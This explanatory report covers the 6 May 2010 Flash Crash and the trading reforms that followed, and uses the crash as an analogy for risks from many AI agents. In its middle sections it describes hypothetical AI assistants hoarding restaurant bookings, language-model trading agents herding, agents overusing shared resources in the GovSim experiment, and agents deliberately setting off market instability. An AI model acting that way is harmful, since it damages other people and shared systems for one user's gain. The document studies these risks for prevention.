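# The 2010 Flash Crash and high-frequency trading as an analogy for mass AI assistants

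## What happened in the markets on 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Part of the fall came from automated trading programs reacting to one another, and nobody has shown that anyone intended it. For these reasons, researchers studying what may happen when many AI agents act for different owners cite the crash as a precedent.

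Share prices had been slipping all day on worries about Greek government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. New York time, they began to fall much faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below its opening level. By a little after 3 p.m. it had regained most of the sudden loss. No economic or company news explained either movement. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that someone who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would not know that hundreds of billions of dollars of market value had vanished and come back.

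### Order books, the E-mini and high-frequency traders

A modern exchange is a computer that keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trader can add an offer to the list and wait, or trade immediately against the best offer already there. A large sale uses up the highest offers to buy, then the next highest, so the price falls. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell immediately without moving the price much, and it depends on how many offers are waiting near the current price.

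The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The buyer of one contract gains $50 for every point the index rises, and the seller loses the same amount. In May 2010, each contract represented a little over $50,000 worth of shares. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance against a fall, because gains on the contracts offset losses on the shares. CME, the Chicago exchange company, runs the only market in E-minis. News about the stock market as a whole tends to affect the E-mini price first.

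That price moves in steps of a quarter of a point, called ticks. In the week of the crash, orders at the best price on each side of the book averaged about 500 contracts, according to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). If the next few price levels held about as many, a sale of 2,000 contracts would have lowered the price by one point, less than a tenth of one per cent.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Much of the time they act as middlemen, buying from someone who wants to sell now and reselling moments later to someone who wants to buy. Some stock exchanges require certain dealers to keep offering both to buy and to sell. The E-mini market had no such rule, so its middlemen could stop trading at any time.

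### The fall, step by step

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures trading, investigated the crash together. Their staffs released joint findings on 30 September 2010, after a preliminary report in May, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early analysis contributed to those findings, quote them at length.

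At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already volatile and the order book was thinner than usual, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The press soon identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

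High-frequency traders and other middlemen bought many of the first contracts, as did long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and simultaneously sold either individual shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades on the stock exchanges. Their trades spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

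High-frequency traders do not keep what they buy, and they soon began selling too. In the four minutes from 2:41, the E-mini fell about 3 per cent. With too few outside buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which the SEC and CFTC staffs called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

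The mutual fund's program counted all of this as volume. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the 9 per cent rule requires 900 sales in the next. If 40,000 trade, it requires 3,600, even if the extra 30,000 trades are a few firms passing the same contracts back and forth and no new investor is buying. Such a rule treats heavy trading as a sign that the market can absorb more sales, which may be a fair guess on an ordinary day. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) identified the resulting feedback loop as the central point of the official account, in which the first sales raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

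The strength of such a loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. If each of the 900 contracts the program sells trades only once, they add 81 to the next minute's quota. If each changes hands eight times within the minute, they add 648, and the program's pace settles at about three and a half times what it would be with outside trading alone. Above about eleven times, the pace keeps rising because each round of selling leads to a larger one. These figures are calculated, not measured from the day's trading, but the actual sale took only about twenty minutes. At the average pace of the three previous days, some 5,900 contracts per minute, the same rule would have needed more than two hours.

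By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), CME's chairman, told the Senate that in the last moments, sales of 1,100 contracts by several traders pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. Sales of that size would have moved the price about half a point in a book with 500 contracts at every price level.

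At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. CME had built it to interrupt chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini more than six points, the exchange's computer halts all trades. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, and the market reopens with an auction. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

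Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had started to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and some firms then traded less or left the market. Stop orders from ordinary investors kept arriving, but there were few genuine buyers. Some of these orders were filled against stub quotes, which are placeholder offers that dealers post at absurd prices, such as one cent, and do not expect anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. These extreme prices led regulators to introduce circuit breakers for single shares, which pause trading automatically when a price moves too far too fast.

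### What the high-frequency traders did

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers that afternoon and then among the sellers, so it is not obvious how much they were to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good evidence on this because they used CFTC records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which cover more than 15,000 accounts and identify the buyer's and seller's accounts in each trade.

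Nobody in this market has to register as a high-frequency trader, so the researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour. To count as a middleman, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its net position at the close had to average no more than 5 per cent of its trading for the day, and its position from minute to minute could typically differ from the closing one by at most 0.5 per cent of the day's trading. The researchers classed the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders and the rest, a little under 200, as market makers. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May even if they behaved differently that day.

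The 16 high-frequency trading accounts did about a third of all E-mini trading on the days before the crash, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or earlier. During the fall, long-term sellers sold roughly 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. The high-frequency traders could have absorbed perhaps an eighth of that gap before reaching their largest holding. They also held too little to have started the fall. They were buying in its first minutes, and even if they had gone from owning 4,000 contracts to owing 4,000, they would have sold only about a tenth as many as the mutual fund's order. Kyle, one of the paper's co-authors, says in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

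High-frequency traders made the crash worse. Shortly before the five-second pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further as they sold. That amount would be trivial in a full order book, but it was nearly twice what remained in the book at 2:45:28. Kyle adds that their hot-potato trading sped up the 75,000-contract sale and so probably increased its effect on the price.

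As far as Kirilenko and colleagues can tell, the high-frequency traders did not behave differently from usual. The researchers compared the change in the group's holdings with the change in price for every second of trading. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in seconds when the price rose and sell in seconds when it fell, by about 32 contracts for each tick. Market makers did the reverse, as middlemen are expected to. During the fall on 6 May, this relationship changed for market makers but hardly changed for high-frequency traders. In the rebound the high-frequency traders' pattern shifted as well, though a test of all the changes together found nothing significant. The method could have missed a modest change, because it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the second-to-second variation in the group's holdings and the fall lasted just over 13 minutes.

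The unchanged pattern was not harmless, however. On the days before the crash, these 16 accounts made 34 per cent of all sales that hit standing offers to buy, but 55 per cent of those made just before the price stepped down. Programs that sell just ahead of a falling price do little damage while the order book is full, but on 6 May they kept selling this way as the book emptied.

### Disputes over the cause

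CME Group (2010) rejected the emphasis on the mutual fund in a statement issued the day after the official findings. It called the sale a legitimate hedge and noted that it made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini trading. The fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

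CME was defending its own market and a customer, but its figures do not conflict with the regulators'. The SEC and CFTC staffs also found that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Prices then rose while it sold the other 40,000 in a few minutes, so a big, fast sale was evidently not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present. CME's percentages are less persuasive, because they compare the fund's sales with a total inflated by the same firms trading contracts back and forth. A better comparison is with the 34,000 contracts by which long-term traders' sales exceeded their purchases during the fall. The program's 35,000 sales are enough to account for that entire gap.

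Nanex, a market-data company, also objected that the fund's program had only placed offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who obtained the fund's trading records, found that about half of its orders were the kind that trade immediately.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, blame the thin market on "toxic" order flow, meaning orders from people who know more than the middlemen they trade with, so that the middlemen lose money. Their measure, VPIN, estimates this toxicity from the imbalance between buying and selling within successive blocks of trading volume. They report that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash, and they argue that the crash might not have happened if the middlemen had stayed in the market.

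Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, tested VPIN and found that it predicted short-run volatility poorly and reached its record high after the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied, in a rejoinder with the same main title, that the test used a method they do not advocate. Because the two sides disagree on how to calculate VPIN, it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the crash. The simpler claim that middlemen withdrew, and that their withdrawal mattered, does not depend on VPIN.

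Normally, if E-minis become cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY until the gap closes, so a seller in Chicago is in effect selling to buyers in other markets too. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) argues that this activity broke down, leaving the fund to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen reports that at the widest point a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY, an enormous gap for two nearly identical products. He puts the fund's loss from selling at the lower E-mini prices at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The two researchers call their evidence for the mechanism "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause of the crash is still not understood. Their account is compatible with the official one,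 in which arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market in its early minutes, since the arbitrageurs may have done that and then stopped.

In April 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them in order to mislead other traders. On 6 May 2010 he had kept about $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini order book, a little above the market price, and changed or replaced them about 19,000 times. The government alleged that the apparent selling pressure helped push the price down. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

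Aldrich and colleagues checked the allegation against the complete order book, millisecond by millisecond. Sell orders far from the current price did pile up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied. But on the days they examined, imbalances that far from the current price had almost no bearing on where prices went next. They conclude that Sarao's orders are very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the official explanation of an unsettled market and a badly executed large sale fits the data. They cannot rule out that some firm's program was monitoring those orders and reacted to them. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by stating that both it and the regulators had cleared the futures market of causing the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the official findings, which start with a sale of E-mini futures.

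The same researchers found a fault in the data traders were receiving. Reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, and the delay grew, so anyone relying on them saw increasingly outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as delayed, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The recovery also came just after the five-second pause in the E-mini, which the SEC and CFTC staffs had linked to the turnaround. Aldrich and colleagues leave the role of the late reports open. The late reports may have been only a symptom of frantic trading, or they may have given firms a good reason to withdraw until they could trust their data again. The pause may also have helped only because it gave the data time to catch up.

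## How writers on multi-agent AI risk use the crash and the race for speed

### The argument from the crash

The main source for the analogy is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). In this survey, more than forty researchers describe harms that could arise from many AI agents interacting, as opposed to faults in a single agent. They present the crash as one of the best-known examples of what they call destabilising dynamics. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, their argument runs roughly as follows:

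1. When agents react to one another, the effects of one agent's action feed into the next agent's decision. The resulting feedback loop can amplify a small disturbance.
2. Competition pushes owners to use agents that act much faster than people can supervise them, so a loop can do its damage before anyone steps in.
3. Agents that have similar strategies and follow the same signals tend to act at the same moment.
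4. If a handful of frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) make the decisions for a vast number of agents, then agents that look independent will in fact be similar.
5. Sudden collective failures should therefore become more common as fast AI agents spread, in trading and elsewhere.

The mutual fund's program supports the point about feedback well, because it sped up in response to volume it had helped to create. But it followed a fixed rule, and the high-frequency traders mostly kept to their usual pattern, while much of the theory that Hammond and colleagues cite is about agents that learn and change their strategies. In mathematical models of such agents, tiny differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes, and this chaotic behaviour can become the norm as the number of agents grows. Most of that work used small, abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues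 knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier systems of 2025. The crash is not evidence of chaos among learning agents, but it does show that programs can do a lot of damage together without learning.

The crash also supports the point about speed. The E-mini's final plunge took about half a second, too fast for a person to step in, and an automatic pause stopped trading.

The evidence on similarity is mixed. During the hot-potato trading, high-frequency traders bought from one another, so they were not all doing the same thing. The automatic pauses at many firms soon afterwards are better evidence of similarity, because similar rules responded to one signal and buyers disappeared together. Hammond and colleagues make their points about similarity cautiously, in a footnote.

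The 2010 crash doesn't test the claim about shared models, because the trading firms ran their own programs. The claim rests instead on the high cost of training a leading model, which few companies can afford, and on the heavy overlap in the models' training data. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that newer developers had begun to produce comparable models more cheaply, which could weaken the concern. However, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic designs for AI traders, cites evidence that trading agents built on language models herd, meaning they follow the crowd and amplify its movements.

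The survey's case study of the crash says that trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time on the previous day because high-frequency trading algorithms were present. This is wrong, or at least misleading, because those algorithms were present on the previous day too. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' share of E-mini volume fell from 34 per cent on the three earlier days to 29 per cent on 6 May, so other traders' volume grew faster than theirs. The survey's explanation is closer to the truth for the brief spell of hot-potato trading. The case study also acknowledges that the algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances, which agrees with the trading records.

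### From traders to personal assistants

Hammond and colleagues use AI assistants, meaning AI systems that each act for one person, to illustrate conflicts between private and common interests. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. They call this plausible but very low-stakes. Few people do it today because calling every restaurant takes effort, and Hammond and colleagues observe elsewhere in their survey that many social arrangements work only because people are limited in number and ability.

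Their other example is hyper-switching, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's term for very frequent changes of product or provider once software does the searching and switching. They suggest it could cause financial instability, such as a run on bank deposits, and refer the reader to the case study of the crash.

They do not trace the steps from one to the other, and mass switching does not always create a feedback loop. Suppose thousands of assistants move their users to a cheaper electricity supplier on the same morning. This is correlated behaviour, and it may hurt the old supplier, but one customer's departure gives the next no new reason to leave. A loop would form if the old supplier had to spread its fixed costs over fewer customers and raised its prices, which led more assistants to switch.

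In their survey, Hammond and colleagues propose remedies borrowed from finance. Regulators could require a pause when a system of agents passes some threshold, for which the survey cites the halt in trading on 6 May as a model. Regulators could also make agents return to earlier strategies, limit how much and how often agents learn, or control whether models update at the same time. They could limit the number of agents that interact, either by technical means or through a charge that rises with congestion. To reduce the risk from shared models, Hammond and colleagues recommend using a greater variety of models and releasing updates gradually.

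These measures address different premises. A pause gives people time to catch up with fast agents, while staggered updates make it less likely that millions of agents change their behaviour at once. Limiting the number of agents may weaken the feedback loops. The paper concedes that enforcement would be difficult, because nobody can easily restrain agents built on openly released models, and developers and users live under many different legal systems.

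### Why trading firms race

High-frequency trading also offers writers on AI a precedent that has little to do with crashes. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that the way exchanges process orders forces firms into a wasteful competition for speed. Firms compete over latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public news by reaching an out-of-date price offer before its owner can withdraw it.

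In an invented example, a share in a fund is worth $100. A trading firm offers to buy a share at $99.99 and to sell one at $100.01, so it earns one cent whenever an ordinary investor trades with it. Then the E-mini price jumps in Chicago, and everyone can see that the fund's share is now worth $100.10. The firm's offer to sell at $100.01 is now nine cents too cheap.

The firm sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same instant, nine rival firms send messages to accept it. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the cancellation has a one-in-ten chance of being first. Otherwise the firm loses nine cents, although it knew as much as its rivals and reacted as quickly.

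Firms that post offers must recover these losses from investors. In the economists' model, each investor who trades pays half the gap between buying and selling prices. The gap settles where investors' total payments per minute equal the total profit per minute from exploitable price jumps. With nine investors and one ten-cent jump per minute, half the gap is one cent, as in the example. Investors then pay nine cents a minute in total, which equals the profit from the jump for whichever firm wins the race. After its losses, the firm that posts the offers keeps an average of 0.9 cents a minute. Each of its nine rivals averages the same, so no firm gains by changing roles.

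Now suppose one of the ten firms buys a faster connection. It wins every race and makes nine cents a minute instead of 0.9. The others make nothing, so they have to buy the same connection or leave the business. Once all ten have it, each again has a one-in-ten chance of winning a race and makes 0.9 cents a minute, minus the cost of the connection. All ten would be better off if none had bought it, but a firm that holds back alone makes nothing. In the model, firms keep joining and spending until their total spending on speed equals the whole prize, which investors pay for.

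Firms have spent heavily on speed. Budish's slides on the research, *Viewpoint* (2023), give the example of Spread Networks, which invested $300 million in 2010 in a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but faster links soon made it obsolete. Firms now commonly measure their speed advantages in millionths or billionths of a second.

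### How batch auctions would end the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Each exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them together at a single price.

Trading in periodic auctions would make small speed advantages matter much less often. If the fastest firm is one millisecond ahead and auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, its advantage counts only for news that arrives in the last moments before an auction, about 1 per cent of the time. For all other news, slower firms can cancel their offers before the auction closes.

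Even in those last moments, fast firms would have to compete on price, because being first would no longer help. If several of them wanted the share on offer at $100.01, they would bid the auction price up towards $100.10. The owner of the out-of-date offer would receive that price and lose little or nothing.

Exchanges have had little reason to switch to batch auctions. Budish estimates that US stock exchanges earn over $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and data, while competition has pushed their ordinary trading fees close to zero. In a model he built with two colleagues, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would win customers, but rivals could copy it, and the profits would then disappear along with the income from speed. All the exchanges may therefore prefer the present system, though Budish thinks a push from regulators, short of an order, could be enough to get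 one to switch.

The race for speed and the crash are loosely connected. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batch auctions would encourage firms to offer more shares near the current price, which should make small flash crashes less likely. They also criticized continuous trading for being designed, in effect, as if computers were infinitely fast. In his slides, Budish mentions 6 May 2010 as a day when exchanges' computers fell behind. But batch auctions would not have changed the mutual fund's instruction to sell regardless of price, and nobody has shown that they would have prevented the crash.

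### Measuring the race in London

For years nobody could measure how much latency arbitrage there was, because ordinary market data record only successful attempts to trade. If nine firms try to accept an offer and one succeeds, the data show one trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this with the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange send each other, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Two of the three worked at the UK's financial regulator, and they got the data through a formal legal request. Their sample covers the 350 largest UK-listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, counts 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

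A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner was most often only five to ten millionths of a second ahead of the first loser. In about 4 per cent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

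The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly one in five races if profit is measured a second later. At 537 races a day, that is about £1,000 a day for each share listing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. They also estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, a figure they extrapolated from London in 2015. The size of the problem depends on what counts as a race. Under the broadest definition they tried, races made up 44 per cent of FTSE 100 volume.

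The same study notes that electronic trading has, on the whole, made trading cheaper than it was on exchange floors. The race wastes part of that saving. Each investor loses so little that few have a reason to complain, while a small number of firms have billions of dollars to defend.

### Two different warnings about assistants

The crash was a problem of instability, while the race for speed is one of wasteful competition. If assistants fail as the markets did on 6 May, the failure will be rare, sudden and obvious. If they repeat the race for speed, people will pay a little more for many things, or pay for better assistants just to keep up, and with no collapse, the waste may be hard to notice.

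The restaurant example is a case of the race for speed. Once some assistants book every table in town, restaurants look full, and other assistants have to book earlier and at more restaurants to find a table. Diners as a group end up with no more tables than before, and restaurants get many cancellations. A circuit breaker would not help, because the race would resume as soon as the pause ended. Something like a batch auction might help. A restaurant could collect requests until noon and then allocate all its tables at once, so that being first brought no advantage.

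Hammond and colleagues cite some experimental evidence of a related problem, the overuse of shared resources. In a 2024 experiment called GovSim, groups of agents built on language models shared a lake for fishing, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, so the result shows that the problem can occur, but not how often current assistants would cause it.

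In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use both precedents. They describe a possible economy in which agents trade with one another too fast for any person to follow. They call the crash a "critical cautionary tale" and worry that a similar collapse among agents could spread to the human economy. To limit the spread, they suggest keeping agents' markets partly separate, possibly with their own currency. They overstate the precedent when they write that trading algorithms "triggered" the collapse. Kirilenko and colleagues, whom they cite for this claim, present evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the fall.

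Tomašev and colleagues also predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain for their users faster and faster because each user wants the best deal. In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for a payment that its user can spend on something they value more. They suggest that the computing power used for such bargaining could be seen as a way of finding agreement.

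In latency arbitrage, extra speed only changes which firm gets the nine cents. By contrast, extra computation creates value if it helps two assistants find an exchange that suits both users. If it only decides who gets the last room at a fixed price, the assistants are in the same kind of race as the trading firms. Either way, people with weaker assistants could lose out. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that when assistants negotiate, the more capable ones get better deals for their users.

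### Other uses of the crash

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, cited the crash in a July 2024 *Atlantic* article calling for controls on AI agents. Later writers have used the crash to make several different points.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) contrasts a flash crash with an ordinary mistake. If an assistant books the wrong flight, its user will trust it less next time. The article's greater concern is that millions or billions of agents could each do what their owners want and still cause a cascade that nobody predicted, in finance or elsewhere. Users cannot easily learn from such a failure, because no single assistant has done anything wrong.

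*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also describes the crash as a case where participants behaved correctly given their inputs and amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. This description fits the high-frequency traders better than the mutual fund. The fund's program followed its instructions, but it was a poor instruction to sell so much regardless of price.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts its account of the crash from Hammond and colleagues. It argues that AI agents would have more flexible ways to exploit such a situation than the algorithms of 2010 had, and might even set off instability on purpose. The crash itself is weak evidence for deliberate destabilization, since Navinder Sarao's spoofing is very unlikely to have caused it.

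*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the most practical treatment. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared this framework for the Australian government. It treats fast feedback as familiar in trading but new in the other areas where organisations are starting to use agents. It describes agents that all watch a public signal, such as a price or a reputation score, and change it by acting on it, so that the next agent reads a signal the others have already moved. The mutual fund's program had the same problem with trading volume.

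Reid and colleagues write mainly for organisations and do not directly analyse dealings between different consumers' assistants. Their remedies differ from those in the 2025 survey because they assume that the open internet may have no central authority able to order a pause. An organisation can, however, put circuit breakers on its own agents, with hard limits on how often they act, how much they spend or consume, and how often they use outside tools. Another Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes building circuit breakers into the markets where agents trade, ranging from limits on their rate of activity to a full pause. Both proposals require someone to choose the thresholds, which Reid and colleagues admit is not simple.

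## The trading rules that followed and how well they have held

Within weeks of the crash on 6 May 2010, US regulators dealt with its most visible failure, trades in individual stocks at absurd prices. Other reforms took years, and in late 2026 the SEC is still rewriting one that it first proposed less than three weeks after the crash.

### Price limits for single shares

After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. prices. The SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), told the Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that about 70 per cent of the securities affected were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares or bonds and trade like a single share. Trades within the cut-off stood, even if the losses were large. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 per cent, and anyone who sold at the bottom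 had to accept that price.

From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved more than 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. The pause gave buyers time to arrive, but it began only after a trade at a bad price had gone through. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*.

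The replacement, limit up-limit down, prevents the bad trade itself. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The system calculates a reference price for each share, normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade outside a band around it. For most of the day, the band for shares priced above $3 is 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most smaller ones.

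The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25, which may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose sellers lower their best offer to $23.75. Buyers can still accept that price, but the share cannot trade below it. If buyers take those shares or the sellers cancel their offers within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. Otherwise trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. Under these rules Accenture, at about $40 a share, could not have traded at one cent, because its lower limit would have been about $38.

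The bands move with recent prices, so they limit how fast a share can fall more than how far. The E-mini's 3 per cent drop in four minutes would have stayed within a 5 per cent band.

Regulators also banned stub quotes, starting in December 2010. For most large companies' shares, dealers' quotes must now stay within 8 per cent of the best price during the main part of the day. Dealers can still move their quotes several per cent away when they are nervous, so the ban prevents one-cent trades but doesn't supply the buyers who were missing during the crash.

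In 2025 stocks and funds reached the edge of their price bands 97,195 times, which led to 10,763 trading pauses, or about one for every nine times. That was 22.5 per cent more pauses than in 2024, but the roughly one thousand stocks of large companies had only about two a week in total. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands. Its members are the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, so they were assessing their own system.

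The committee was mainly concerned about trading at night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. Exchanges expected to open overnight sessions on 6 December 2026, according to the submission letter for the LULD Plan. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the temporary limits they proposed, which would stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. at 20 per cent below the lower of two evening prices and 20 per cent above the higher. A share that closed at $25 and last traded at $26 before 7:45 p.m. could trade between $20 and $31.20, a range more than four times as wide as in the daytime example.

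### Halts for the whole market

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010. Exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the crash of the previous October, and they had halted trading only once, on 27 October 1997, according to IEX, a stock exchange. The first level required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, but on 6 May 2010 the index was down at most 9.16 per cent from the previous day's close. A 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading at that time of day anyway, because the first level no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

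Since 2013 the breakers have been based on the broader S&P 500. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous close halts trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The SEC made the system permanent in 2022.

On 6 May the S&P 500 fell more than 8 per cent, so the new rule would have halted trading. The halt would have come after most of the fall, but probably in time to prevent the one-cent trades in Accenture at 2:49.

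A halt now stops all stock exchanges and the related futures markets together, which also removes a problem that Schapiro described. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange switched some shares to slow, manual trading while other exchanges continued automatically. Some people suspected that orders then moved to exchanges with fewer buyers.

### Checks on orders and on exchanges' computers

Before 2010 some brokers let trading firms send unchecked orders to exchanges under the broker's name. The SEC's market access rule ended this practice. Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's system must check that it stays within preset credit or capital limits and does not look like a mistake in price or size. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it that November.

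These checks are better suited to catching typing errors and runaway programs than a sale like the mutual fund's, which was deliberate and went to the market in small pieces. The rule also covers securities, not futures such as the E-mini.

Another rule, Regulation SCI, deals with failures in the exchanges' computers, such as the late price reports of 6 May. The law firm Bracewell's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* lists the crash among the events that led to it. The rule, adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading systems to test their systems, prepare backups and report serious problems to the SEC. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to more of the firms the market depends on. It withdrew that proposal in June 2025 (Free Writings & Perspectives, 2025) but left the original rule in place.

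### Records of who traded what

The CFTC could study E-mini trading account by account, but the SEC had no equivalent record for shares. By Schapiro's count, more than 17 million trades in listed shares took place between 2 and 3 p.m. on 6 May, and her staff had to piece together data from exchanges and brokers. On 26 May 2010 the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would track every order in US shares and options from start to finish.

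The consolidated audit trail was completed 14 years after the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) traces the delays and costs. The SEC adopted the rule requiring the system in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for it in 2016, and the exchanges reported it complete in July 2024. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million.

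Brokers and privacy campaigners objected as well. A federal court struck down the funding plan in July 2025 but delayed the effect of its ruling. The SEC has since stopped collecting investors' names, addresses and years of birth for the database, and in March 2026 it reduced the amount of data the system keeps and processes.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail from the exchanges and paying for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data, according to Randall (2026) in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The SEC's current chairman, Atkins (2026), wrote in an August letter that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

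Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the proposal would let most firms' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. That is accurate enough to show who was selling in a given minute, but thousands of times too coarse to put firms' own records of a race like those in London in order. The database also excludes futures, so it would not have recorded the sale that began the 2010 crash.

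### Futures and the European rules

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* summarises 14 recommendations that a committee advising the SEC and CFTC made in February 2011. The committee wanted firms to show that they had examined how their programs would behave in very volatile markets. It also suggested rewarding dealers who kept making realistic offers, or requiring them to do so. US regulators never imposed a general duty on high-frequency traders to keep buying during a fall, so these middlemen still have the freedom to leave that mattered so much on 6 May.

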